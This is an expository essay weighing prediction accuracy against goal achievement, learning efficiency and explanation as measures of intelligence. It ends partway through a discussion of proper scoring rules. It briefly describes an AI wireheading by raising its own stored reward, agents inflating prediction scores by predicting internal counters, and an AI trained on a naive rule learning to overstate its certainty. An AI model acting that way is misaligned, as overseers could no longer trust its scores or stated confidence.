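# Whether Prediction Accuracy Is an Adequate Measure of Intelligence in Agents

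## The question and the terms it needs

Prediction accuracy is one of several measures of intelligence that researchers have proposed. By this measure, a person, an animal or a computer program is intelligent to the degree that its predictions match what happens. Part of the appeal is that the measure could apply to all three. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, and a crow cannot take the test, but people, crows and programs can all make predictions that turn out wrong. Gamez (2025) proposes such a measure in *P* and hopes to use it to rank humans, animals and AI systems on one ratio scale. A ratio scale has a true zero, as length and mass do, so "twice as intelligent" would make sense.

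The main objection is that an agent can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. For example, its surroundings may rarely change, or its task may be very small. Most of the work in building a measure of intelligence based on accuracy goes into ruling out such reasons, so it is unclear how much of the final score still reflects accuracy.

### Agents, predictions and accuracy

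An *agent* is a system that receives observations and takes actions that affect what it observes next. Its *environment* is everything outside it that produces the observations and responds to the actions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, a well-known attempt at a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, treat the two as exchanging signals, with perceptions going in and actions coming out. Nothing here depends on what the agent consists of. A dog in a kitchen fits, and so does a chess program whose whole environment is a board and an opponent. A system that only forecasts sits at the edge of the definition, since a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. (This will matter, because one way of inflating a score is open only to an agent that can act.)

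A *prediction* is an expectation about something the agent has not yet observed, and the agent need not put it into words or numbers. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives as examples the colour someone expects to see through the window, the next word on a web page and the next street sign on the drive to the airport. Gamez's *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, which predates *P*, uses the word more broadly, to include guesses about the past (the Big Bang), guesses about places out of sight (what the children are eating at school), and the label that a face-recognition program attaches to a photograph.

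*Accuracy* is how closely predictions match what happens, as measured by a stated scoring rule, a formula that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest rule is the percentage of right answers, which is crude but enough to show what can go wrong. *Prediction error* is the mismatch between what an agent predicted and what it observed. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, divide accuracy into trueness and precision, which they explain with shots at a target. Trueness is how near the average shot lands to the bullseye, and precision is how tightly the shots cluster. A forecaster who says tomorrow's high will be between −40 and 50 °C will almost never be wrong, but the forecast has almost no precision.

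Few people would dispute that accurate prediction is a *sign* of intelligence. Some standard intelligence tests use it that way. In Raven's matrices, for example, test-takers pick the shape that best continues a pattern. A sign can be wrong in a particular case without casting much doubt on the theory behind it. A large vocabulary is a sign of wide reading, but if someone turns out to have memorised a dictionary, we look for other evidence of how much they have read.

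Proposing accuracy as the *measure* of intelligence is a much stronger claim than treating it as a sign. Gamez's hypothesis is that "prediction is the most important component of natural and artificial intelligence", so that measuring a system's ability to predict measures its intelligence. Tjøstheim and Stephens defend a related view, starting from biology, in *Intelligence as Accurate Prediction*. If accuracy is the measure, no other evidence can correct a score that looks wrong. An agent whose score has gone up has become more intelligent, and any case where that is absurd counts against the proposal itself. A defender can reply by adjusting the score, as Gamez does, but the adjustments have to be in the formula beforehand. Someone who adds one whenever a result looks absurd is relying on some other idea of intelligence and treating accuracy only as a sign of it.

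### Three predictors

Suppose there are three predictors. A watches a lamp that nobody switches off. Every minute it predicts that the lamp will still be lit a minute later, and it is always right. B forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow and is right 80% of the time. C answers yes-or-no questions about elections, harvests, court cases and football, each a year ahead, and is right 65% of the time.

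Ranking by accuracy puts A first, B second and C last. Hardly anyone would accept that A is the most intelligent, since a card with the word "lit" on it would be just as accurate. Whether B is more intelligent than C is less obvious. B may understand the local weather very well or may live somewhere dry, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

Accuracy can mislead in four ways:

- An easy environment changes so little, or so regularly, that even a very stupid predictor gets it right.
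- An agent can make its world simpler, by acting on it until there is less left to predict.
- On a narrow task, an agent can predict one kind of thing well and be hopeless at everything else.
- Over a short horizon, the present state of affairs is already nearly the answer.

A has the problems of an easy environment, a narrow task and a short horizon. B's task is also narrow, and its horizon is a day. None of the three agents has simplified its world, but A would do so if it had hands and taped down the switch.

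Gamez grants that simple environments are much easier to predict, and that artificial systems often beat people at Go or chess "while being completely useless in the real world". *If Anyone Builds It* describes the stock market as better than any individual human at predicting short-term share prices in general. This is a real but narrow achievement, and it is limited to the short term, where today's share price is a decent guide to tomorrow's.

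Simplifying the world is harder to classify as a fault. Poth and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to reduce its prediction error: it can revise its internal model to fit what it observes, or it can change the world to fit what it predicted. Their simplest example of changing the world is a temperature controller. If the temperature set on the dial is treated as the controller's prediction, the heater makes that prediction come true. Animals do something similar when they reshape their surroundings, which Poth and colleagues consider often useful and sometimes harmful. An agent that makes its world more predictable may therefore be doing something clever, but its accuracy score is the same whether it understood its world or simplified it.

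### What makes a measure adequate

A measure of intelligence is adequate if it ranks the clear cases correctly, applies to different kinds of agent, rises only with the ability it is meant to measure, and is practical to carry out. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) grade eleven proposed tests against twelve properties, most of which fall under one of these four conditions. An exception is the property that a test should register learning over time as well as performance at a single moment.

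A measure of intelligence can be checked against clear cases. Legg and Hutter remark that if the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Gamez argues that someone with top grades, a first-class degree from MIT and groundbreaking research in physics is very probably intelligent, so an intelligence test that gives this person a low score has failed. Gamez also recognizes that this check is limited. An octopus has no grades or publications, and for most animals there is little to compare a score with. Among machines, the clearest cases may be the least intelligent ones, such as A. A measure that doesn't rank A below C is flawed, but the order of B and C is less obvious, and people want a measure to help settle such cases.

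A score that covers different kinds of agent has to mean the same thing for each of them. IQ doesn't, because every score is relative to a group of people. Test makers set the population average at 100 and, in Gamez's description, count each standard deviation as 15 points. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average among machines would keep shifting as technology advanced. Differences in senses make comparison even harder. Gamez imagines a dog, a human and a small robot with only ultrasonic distance sensors in the same room. The robot detects a set of distances, the dog has a three-dimensional map of the room's smells, and the human can see at a glance that a patch of colour on the wall is a map. Marking the human down for failing to predict smells would be unfair, so Gamez compares each agent's predictions with that agent's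 own later internal states instead of with the room. Somebody then has to decide which of the many states inside a brain or a computer should count.

That choice also makes *gaming* easier, meaning raising the score without gaining any ability. Gamez gives the example of a system that keeps a great many internal counters, each going up by one at every step, and predicts all of them correctly. The measure gives each counter very little credit, but the system carries its counters into every environment it enters, so the total ends up large. (Gamez suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the environment.) Ordinary intelligence tests have the same weakness when machines take them, because a machine, unlike a human, can be built as a bundle of specialised algorithms, one for number sequences, another for verbal analogies and so on. Legg and Hutter observe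 that such a bundle might obtain a respectable IQ while being next to useless at anything else.

Practicality often conflicts with the other conditions. The definition in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. This makes it extremely general, but nobody can compute it. It can still be a good definition, because Legg and Hutter separate a definition of intelligence, which fixes what the word means, from a test, which produces a number for an actual system. Accuracy could likewise succeed as a definition and fail as a test, or the reverse. Gamez ran the prediction-based measure on a simulated agent in small mazes, where the program could try every movement in every location, but expects that most situations will require an estimate from limited measurements. Time also limits practicality, since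 C's answers take a year to mark.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on a more general version of this problem, how to replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He thought it made little sense to ask whether such a replacement is right or wrong, and that people should ask whether it is more satisfactory than the alternatives. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four criteria to definitions of intelligence:

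- Similarity: the exact concept should fit most of the cases in which people used the vague one, though not all. Zoologists' concept of a fish leaves out whales, which the old word took in, and biology is better for it.
- Exactness: the wording should be free of ambiguity, which for Chen includes meaning the same thing for humans and for AI systems.
- Fruitfulness: the concept should help people to find general laws. Chen judges this by whether anyone can test for the concept at reasonable cost, and whether test results carry over to performance in the real world.
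- Simplicity: this matters least, and mainly decides between concepts that do about equally well otherwise.

A definition should not fail badly on any of them. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is very exact but has nothing to do with intelligence.

Chen finds the definition of intelligence as predictive ability very fruitful and (without giving an argument) exceptionally simple, but weak on similarity, partly because weather and earthquake forecasting systems would count as intelligent. This objection is stronger against a yes-or-no definition than against a measure. On a scale that also covers people, a low score for a weather model is not obviously wrong, though a score above every person's would be. Chen's case for fruitfulness is also somewhat doubtful. Chen reasons that a system whose predictions are accurate in a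 test should be accurate in similar real environments too. That is true of A, which would predict accurately in any room where the light has been left on. The argument depends mostly on what counts as "similar", so a measure needs a definition of how far similarity extends.

### Kolmogorov complexity

An obvious remedy for A's perfect score is to give less credit for predicting simple things, and for that a measure needs a number for simplicity. The usual choice is *Kolmogorov complexity*: the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of characters. Take two strings of 24 characters each:

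`xyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxy`

`q7f0zk3m9wbf1t8c57x2vqdn`

The instruction "print xy 12 times" produces the repetitive string. The shortest instruction for the random one seems to be "print" followed by the whole string. At this length the difference between the instructions is modest, but it grows quickly as the strings get longer. Printing a million characters of *xy* takes only a larger number in the instruction, while printing a million random characters takes an instruction about a million characters long.

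A short program captures a pattern that a predictor can use. Anyone who has seen the start of the repetitive string can continue it. If the characters of the other string really are random, nobody can guess the next one better than chance. A year's record of A's lamp is the word "lit" repeated half a million times, so its complexity is tiny. Gamez multiplies an agent's accuracy by a measure of how complex its predictions are, so A would score almost zero despite its 100% accuracy.

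No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity was greater than some number far larger than the combined length of the two programs. Together, the two programs would then print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print.

People can estimate a string's complexity by compressing it. The compressed version and the instructions for unpacking it together form a program that produces the string, and the shortest program that does so cannot be longer. Compression therefore gives an upper limit, and the true complexity may be far lower. The digits of pi are the standard example. A file compressor finds no pattern in their order, but a few lines of code can print as many of them as anyone wants, so compression would vastly overstate their complexity.

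## Decide what the measure must capture

Suppose B forecasts tomorrow's rain correctly 80% of the time but never takes an umbrella and gets soaked every week. An accuracy score rates B the same as an equally accurate forecaster who stays dry. Some researchers would accept that result because they take intelligence to be the ability to predict well, or something close to it. Others want to measure what an agent achieves, how quickly it learns or how well it can explain things, and B might do badly on any of these.

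### Accurate prediction

Tjøstheim and Stephens claim only that the ability to produce accurate predictions *approximates* intelligence. For general intelligence they add working memory, which lets an animal set aside the details of the situation in which it learned a pattern and use the pattern to predict events somewhere new. So even on their view, predicting accurately in familiar surroundings is not enough for general intelligence.

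The best argument for prediction as a measure of intelligence is that intelligent action depends on it. Chen, who rejects prediction as a complete definition, argues that an agent with no idea what its actions will lead to is in effect acting at random. In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops pebbles into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink, which makes sense only if the crow expects pebbles to raise the water. Agents have many different goals, so it would be convenient to measure one ability they need for all of them.

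Predictions are also easier to score than actions, because the tester doesn't need to know the agent's goals. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, two minds that start from the same information tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to check against. If several programs learn to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky, for example, the good ones will all predict blue, grey or black.

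The support from brain science is weaker. Gamez draws on theories in which each layer of the brain predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lower layer sends back information about the errors. This would explain why the brain has more connections running down than up, but Gamez concedes there is little evidence for such theories. Tjøstheim and Stephens build partly on the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, but Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, thinks it is probably a wrong turn to use prediction to explain much more of the mind than perception. Prediction accuracy could still be a useful measure if these theories are wrong, just as thermometers were useful long before people knew that heat was the motion of molecules, but the case for it would then have to rest on the results it gives.

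B illustrates the most serious reply, which is that predicting well doesn't by itself make an agent do anything. An agent that cared only about avoiding prediction errors would have no reason to leave a dark room. Chen, citing Tjøstheim and Stephens, lists creativity, learning and speed of inference as further aspects of intelligence that the view leaves unexplained.

### Success at reaching goals

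Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They argue that if an agent did not act in pursuit of a goal, its intelligence would make no practical difference and nobody could observe it. They therefore object to tests that require only predictions. One such test, the C-Test, has people or programs continue letter sequences such as *a, d, g, j* (the answer is *m*) and grades the questions by complexity. Legg and Hutter like its mathematics, but they object that the test-taker cannot affect anything, since success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

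A tester cannot explain a goal to a dog, or to most machines. Legg and Hutter's solution is the animal trainer's: along with every observation the environment sends a number, the reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Their formula for an agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing actions. Given everything that has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action.
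- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's description, in bits.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
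- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all the environments, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The full sum has infinitely many terms, but two are enough to see how it works. One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. In cycle $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb, for nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and the reward for sliding in cycle $k$ is $2^{-k}$. Let the other environment be a single game of chess against a strong opponent, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Assume that the slide has a complexity of 10 bits and the chess game 20. (Actual values depend on the programming language and would be much larger, especially for chess.)

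One agent, the climber, climbs whenever it can and always loses at chess. Its rewards on the slide come in every second cycle, and they add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The other agent is a chess program that always wins but does nothing on the slide except rest, which earns it 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16. Over these two environments, their scores are:

$$\Upsilon(\text{climber}) = 2^{-10} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 2^{-20} \times 0 \approx 0.000326$$

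$$\Upsilon(\text{chess program}) = 2^{-10} \times \tfrac{1}{16} + 2^{-20} \times 1 \approx 0.000062$$

By this measure, the climber is more than five times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter would accept this result. They expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to score very low because it misses even trivial regularities outside chess. In the example, winning at chess can add at most $2^{-20}$, about a millionth, to the score, so a small improvement on the slide raises the score more than mastering chess does.

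Prediction tests fit inside this framework. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action and the coins are the reward. Someone who wants to measure accuracy could therefore keep the formula and restrict $E$ to environments like this one, where only correct predictions earn a reward. The two camps then disagree about which environments belong in $E$.

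The dispute is still real, because an agent can succeed without predicting well. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment so complex that an agent has little hope of predicting what it will observe next, but where the reward is always at its maximum. Every agent succeeds there, even one that does nothing, so a reward score could not distinguish good predictors from bad ones, though an accuracy score might.

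Success can also come from luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has seen the pattern and says "Yes" again, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter deal with this by averaging over many environments, since sensible guesses succeed in most of them. The average doesn't help a tester who has only a few results. Chen raises the same problem about the marshmallow experiment, in which children get more marshmallows if they wait. A tester can't tell from the number of marshmallows a child gets whether the child foresaw the gain, and the simplest way to find out would be to ask the child for a prediction.

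### Gamez's objections to reward

Gamez prefers prediction partly because of objections to measures based on goals and rewards. Some of these objections apply to a carelessly designed test but not to Legg and Hutter's formula.

Two agents work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, which would earn a large reward, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. Gamez argues that a reward-based measure will wrongly rate the stronger agent as more intelligent. In the formula, however, an action is just a symbol, such as "left" or "push", and the environment $\mu$ determines what "push" does. An agent's muscles are therefore part of $\mu$. If the two agents would choose the same symbols in every situation, they are the same $\pi$ and get the same score. The objection does apply to a contest between two actual robots, because each controller comes with its own body. A fair test would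 run both controllers in the same body, or in the same simulation of one.

Another objection is that an agent can achieve some goals without doing anything. Gamez imagines an environment that switches at random between 1 and 0, and an agent that adopts as goals all the possible patterns for the next 1,000 steps. One of the patterns is bound to occur, so the agent achieves one of its goals whatever it does. This cannot happen in Legg and Hutter's framework, where the environment sets the goal by assigning rewards. A milder version remains, because $E$ includes environments that give every agent the same reward regardless of its actions. These environments don't affect the ranking, since they add the same constant to every total, but they do distort ratios. If two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 in the environments where actions matter, and the others add 0.2 to each, the totals are 0.3 and 0.4, and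 the second agent no longer scores twice as high as the first. Anyone who wants a ratio scale, as Gamez does, would have to subtract what an agent scores by acting at random.

An AI system might also raise its own reward variable directly, without achieving anything in its environment, which AI researchers call *wireheading*. The formula rules this out by assuming that the reward comes from outside the agent. That assumption can easily fail in practice, for instance when the computer that runs the agent also stores its score. Legg and Hutter admit that their framework would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its reward, which they compare to a human taking drugs. They say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment. Prediction measures can be gamed in much the same way. In Gamez's example,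 a system raises its accuracy by predicting its own internal counters.

The objection that does hit the formula is about motivation. Gamez points out that people find it highly rewarding to drink beer and watch Netflix, which takes little intelligence, while very intelligent people often choose hard goals and fail to reach them. As for computers, they have no more reason to increase a variable named "reward" than one named "punishment". Legg and Hutter can answer part of this, because they offer every agent the same rewards in the same environments and don't count private satisfactions. But the agent has to want what they offer. Chen gives the example of a puzzle game played by a program built to get the highest score and by a person who mostly wants to have fun. The person may well score lower without being any less intelligent. In the formula, an agent that could easily collect the reward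 but doesn't care about it is indistinguishable from one that can't. (A bored person may also make careless predictions, so accuracy suffers from this too, though asking someone what they expect takes less cooperation than getting them to pursue a goal for hours.)

### Prediction and action together

A measure could include both foresight and action, if prediction leaves out action and reward measures too little of foresight. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and *steering*, which is choosing actions that bring about the outcomes an agent aims for. They appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a *utility function*, which ranks outcomes and fixes how much of one the agent would trade for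 another.

Aesop's fox is an example of this waste. After failing to reach some grapes, it decides that they were probably sour, letting its failure corrupt its prediction of how they taste. If it still believes this later and refuses to pay a rabbit a small amount to fetch them, it has either missed out on grapes it wanted or spent energy jumping for grapes it didn't want.

Accuracy applies only to an agent's probabilities, because there is no correct utility function to compare its own with. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled at steering towards opposite results, so scoring an agent's steering requires knowing its aim. Legg and Hutter's reward can be seen as a way around this, since it gives every agent the same aim.

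The theorem is about how to describe an efficient agent, and doesn't show that real agents have separate parts for predicting and steering. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that predicting well often takes steering. A physicist who wants to predict how some part of the world behaves may have to design an experiment, then change the plan when the half-built apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. So Legg and Hutter's picture of the spectator is a little unfair. C has to decide what to read, whom to ask and when to stop looking in order to forecast elections and harvests a year ahead, and a good score is some evidence that it does this well.

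Chen's *Extended Predictive Hypothesis* defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to come from the prediction, so a child who gets extra marshmallows by accident doesn't meet the definition. Neither does a weather forecasting system, which predicts but gains nothing by it. Chen calls the ability to benefit *gainability*, which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Chen counts two kinds of prediction. Spontaneous prediction is slow, as in planning a route, and the agent can revise it as new information comes in. Reactive prediction makes someone jump out of the way of a truck.

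The main example in favour of this definition is of two people who foresee rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. Chen argues that if intelligence were only prediction, the two would be equally intelligent, however different their results. But the person without the umbrella may not mind getting wet, in which case neither has done anything stupid. Tjøstheim and Stephens leave benefit out of their account, and Chen thinks this is largely because it depends on the judge's opinion. An animal that licks its wound looks intelligent to an observer who believes that licking helps the wound heal, but not to one who believes that it causes infection. Chen replies that the everyday concept of intelligence has subjective elements anyway. That may be true, but it doesn't much help someone building a measure, who can't have two testers giving the same animal different scores. A test that Chen sketches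 offers a better answer, because the tester settles in advance what counts as a benefit. The tester asks a laundry robot in a simulation when it would be best to hang the washing out and bring it in, then checks at the end how wet the clothes are.

Suppose the person without the umbrella does want to stay dry. A defender of prediction can say that the test should have required three predictions instead of one: whether it will rain, whether the person will be wet at noon if they take the umbrella, and whether they will be wet at noon if they don't. Someone who gets all of these right and wants to be dry has little left to work out. To answer such questions in general, an agent needs a *world model*, an internal representation of how its environment changes, including in response to its own actions. A weather forecasting system doesn't need to model the effects of its own actions, which may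 be part of why people hesitate to call it intelligent. A measure of prediction could detect this difference by including questions about the effects of an agent's actions.

Another of Chen's examples is harder to deal with in this way. Two people predict a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the harvest, expecting it to get cheaper. The other reserves olive presses at a reasonable price and makes a fortune by renting them out when everyone needs one. The first person might have predicted the rent of presses perfectly if asked, but never thought to wonder about it. A tester's list of questions will always miss the ability to think of options, because the tester has already thought of them. Chen probably overstates the point in saying that an agent with many ideas can be highly intelligent even if its predictions are poor. An agent with ten ideas and no notion of which will work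 isn't obviously better off than one with a single good idea, and Chen's own definition requires accuracy.

The combined approach assumes that prediction and benefit together cover most of intelligence. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) accepts this for everyday human and animal life but doubts that it holds for minds far beyond the human level. Such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, so prediction could matter less to them, and the concern with reward may come from material scarcity. Goertzel also quotes Matt Mahoney, who argues that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed the human brain in knowledge and computing power, and that their intelligence does not seem related to prediction.

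Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and Mahoney's examples are not clear cases of intelligence. Scoring a large collective on its predictions can also make sense whatever its members are trying to do, as the stock market shows. Goertzel's doubts change little for a measure that covers crows, people and computer programs. They are a better reason to distrust the same scale at levels far above any where it has been checked.

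### Learning efficiency

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. A big enough table could do just as well at forecasting or chess. Legg and Hutter say they do not care how absurd an agent's inner workings are. They define an agent as intelligent if it does well in a wide range of environments.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. He argues that skill alone reveals little about a system, because its developers can achieve almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A lookup table is the extreme case because its makers put in all the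 knowledge and it learns nothing.

Accuracy has this weakness too. Suppose A's lamp starts to blink in a complicated pattern. One agent works out the pattern after 20 blinks and another after 20,000, and each predicts every blink correctly from then on. A test that begins after both have learned the pattern will give them the same score, although most people would say that the first agent had shown more intelligence. Psychologists distinguish between *crystallised* intelligence, a store of knowledge and methods, and *fluid* intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Gamez illustrates the difference with a Rubik's cube. Most people who can solve one have learned a series of standard moves, and adapting what they know to a different puzzle would take fluid intelligence. An accuracy score mixes the two kinds of intelligence, which Chollet wants to separate.

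Chen rejects learning efficiency as a definition, partly on the grounds that it assumes unlimited data and computing power. This reverses Chollet's view, which is that unlimited data would hide the difference between an intelligent system and an unintelligent one. Chen also objects that children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. It is plausible that children are better at picking up an accent, but much less so that they are better at learning algebra. Chen's best objection is that learning curves can cross. If one student quickly learns 90% of a subject and then slows down, while another starts slowly and overtakes near the end, which of them learns more efficiently depends on when the tester compares them.

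Chollet's paper came with a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The answer is in a sense a prediction that is either right or wrong, so the test measures accuracy. It also tests learning, because the puzzles have different rules and only a few examples each, so that practice should help as little as possible. Developers can still weaken the test by training a system on large numbers of similar puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles, and its leaderboard shows the cost per puzzle alongside the accuracy. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The agent has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning by trying things out, and its score depends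 on how many actions it needs compared with people.

A measure can capture learning efficiency and still be based on prediction. As Chen points out, one can treat learning efficiency as the speed at which an agent's predictions improve with new information. A tester could record accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and publish the whole curve, which would also avoid having to choose a single point at which to measure accuracy.

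### Explanation

Someone who has memorised the tide tables for Dover can predict next month's high tides as well as an oceanographer can, but the physicist David Deutsch would say that only the oceanographer has the more valuable kind of knowledge. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch argues against the idea that the purpose of scientific theories is to predict the results of experiments. In the opening chapter, he asks readers to imagine that an extraterrestrial scientist has given humanity an "oracle" that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but provides no explanations.

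In some sense the oracle would contain the knowledge needed to build an interstellar spaceship. Engineers could describe a design to it and learn that the ship would explode on take-off. They would still have to work out why, and they couldn't begin to improve the design without understanding how the ship was supposed to work. Deutsch concludes that "even perfect, universal prediction" is no substitute for explanation. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, because people can learn the result of any experiment by carrying it out.

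The oracle is a hard case for an accuracy measure because it would get a perfect score however varied and difficult the questions were. The comparison with the physical world is the weaker part of the argument. A prediction has to come before the result, and the world produces the result only by going through the experiment, so it isn't predicting anything.

Almost no arrangement of metal and fuel is a working spaceship, so the engineers would need some idea of which designs to try, however fast the oracle was. This weakens the more direct reply that, with a fast enough oracle, they could do without explanations by submitting one design after another and building the first that flies. The oracle only answers the questions that people put to it. Like the person who failed to think of olive presses, it doesn't come up with the possibilities to test.

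For imperfect predictors, explanation and prediction are closer than Deutsch suggests. The memoriser and the oceanographer do equally well only while the questions resemble the tables. If asked what the tides would be like with the Moon twice as far away, the memoriser cannot answer, while the oceanographer can work out that the Moon's pull on the tides would fall to about an eighth. Nobody could check that answer by observation, but they could check a prediction of how a planned harbour wall or a new shipping channel would change the tides. A test with questions about changed conditions can therefore detect much of what an explanation provides, even if the agent never explains anything.

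### Whether better prediction brings better action

If more accurate agents nearly always acted more effectively, most of these disagreements would matter little in practice, because accuracy would be a good stand-in for the rest. AI researchers have some evidence on this from *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a model that predicts the results of its actions and uses it to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers typically train the model to predict the next moment more accurately, hoping that better predictions will lead to better choices.

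In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nathan Lambert and colleagues (2020) compared how well various models predicted the next step in simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, with how much reward a program earned by using them. The two did not always go together. They also searched for and found small changes to a good model that hurt performance but barely affected its predictive score. This can happen because the usual score doesn't distinguish between errors that matter for the task and errors that don't. A pole-balancing program spends most of its time with the pole nearly upright, so an error about that position can make the program fail, while an error about a pole that is already falling over may not matter. When they gave more weight in training to the situations that mattered for the task, performance improved in some of their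 experiments.

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games using a learned model. The model predicts the reward, the eventual outcome and which moves are promising, but it isn't trained to predict what the board or screen will look like. A test of how well it predicts its next observation would barely apply to it, yet MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go. Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2023) did train their program, DreamerV3, to predict its observations as well as its rewards, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes a long series of steps, without any human examples. Learning to predict observations can therefore work very well, but it isn't necessary, and a better predictive score doesn't guarantee better action.

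*More accurate models can be worse*, an online essay, uses two stories to argue that having more information can leave someone worse off. In the first, a hungry tourist has a map of restaurants and sights, and a villain swaps it for a thick book that lists every resident's home. The book contains far more information about the city but is useless for finding lunch. In the second, more information fails to help even on average over all the goals somebody could have. The villain locks the tourist in a deadly room and offers a whole library about the room's killing mechanisms in exchange for the book. The tourist accepts, then learns that the password for the door was on page 152 of the book. Almost any goal requires getting out alive, so the trade was bad for nearly every goal.

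These cases are invented, but one commenter on the essay describes a familiar problem in real databases. The software uses statistics about the data to select a search method, and adding more detailed statistics occasionally leads it to select a slower one.

Another commenter questions whether the book is the more accurate model at all. The commenter argues that accuracy is always accuracy on some set of questions, and that the natural set for an agent is the questions it has to answer to decide what to do. On the tourist's questions, the map is much more accurate than the book. The essay's author replies that in practice engineers instead score models on samples of whatever data they have. Both are right, and a tester can improve on the engineers' method by asking about the consequences of actions open to the agent and giving more weight to the answers on which more depends. But how much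 depends on an answer is determined by the agent's goals, so a tester who weights questions this way loses one attraction of accuracy, which was being able to ignore those goals.

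## Score the predictions against a baseline

The percentages of right answers used to introduce A, B and C leave out much of what a predictor knows. If B thinks there is a 55% chance of rain tomorrow and a neighbour thinks there is a 95% chance, both answer "rain" and get the same mark. A tester can learn more by asking for probabilities and scoring those, but the most obvious scoring rule rewards agents for claiming to be surer than they are.

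### Rules that reward honesty

The obvious rule is to score an agent by the probability it gave to whatever happened. Suppose B believes, correctly, that the chance of rain is 80%. If B says 80%, it scores 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If B says 100%, it scores 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.80. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI trained on this rule would learn to put 100% on whatever it thought most likely. The tester would again have only yes-or-no answers.

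Under a *proper* scoring rule, an agent can expect its best score by stating the probability it actually believes. The *Brier score* is $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else. When the true chance of rain is 80%, B's average scores are:

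| B says | Stated probability (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.196 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.200 | minus infinity |

Exaggeration pays only under the obvious rule. A little algebra shows why it never pays under the Brier score. If the true chance is $p$, the average score is

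$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

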